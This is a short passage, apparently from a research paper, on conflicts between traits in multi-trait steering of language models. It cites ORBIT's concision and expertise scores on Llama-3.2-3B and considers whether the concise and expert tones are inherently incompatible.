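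Some traits conflict by definition. No method can produce an answer that is both all lowercase and all uppercase. Other traits conflict only partly. For example, Radevski and colleagues ask for German text in title case, which clashes with the German rule for capitalising nouns.

Among the trait pairs in the published repairs, concise and expert tones are the best candidate for a real conflict between traits. In Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT raised concision from 5.75 to 6.38 and expertise from 7.50 to 7.69, and no other method that Ghasemi and colleagues tried on this pair did better. Their criteria for an expert answer include references to research and detailed analysis, while their concise prompt specifies minimal words without elaboration. A single answer may therefore be unable to satisfy both definitions, regardless of the vectors used. But Ghasemi and colleagues didn't test a prompt requesting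 both tones, so the steering methods may still be the cause.
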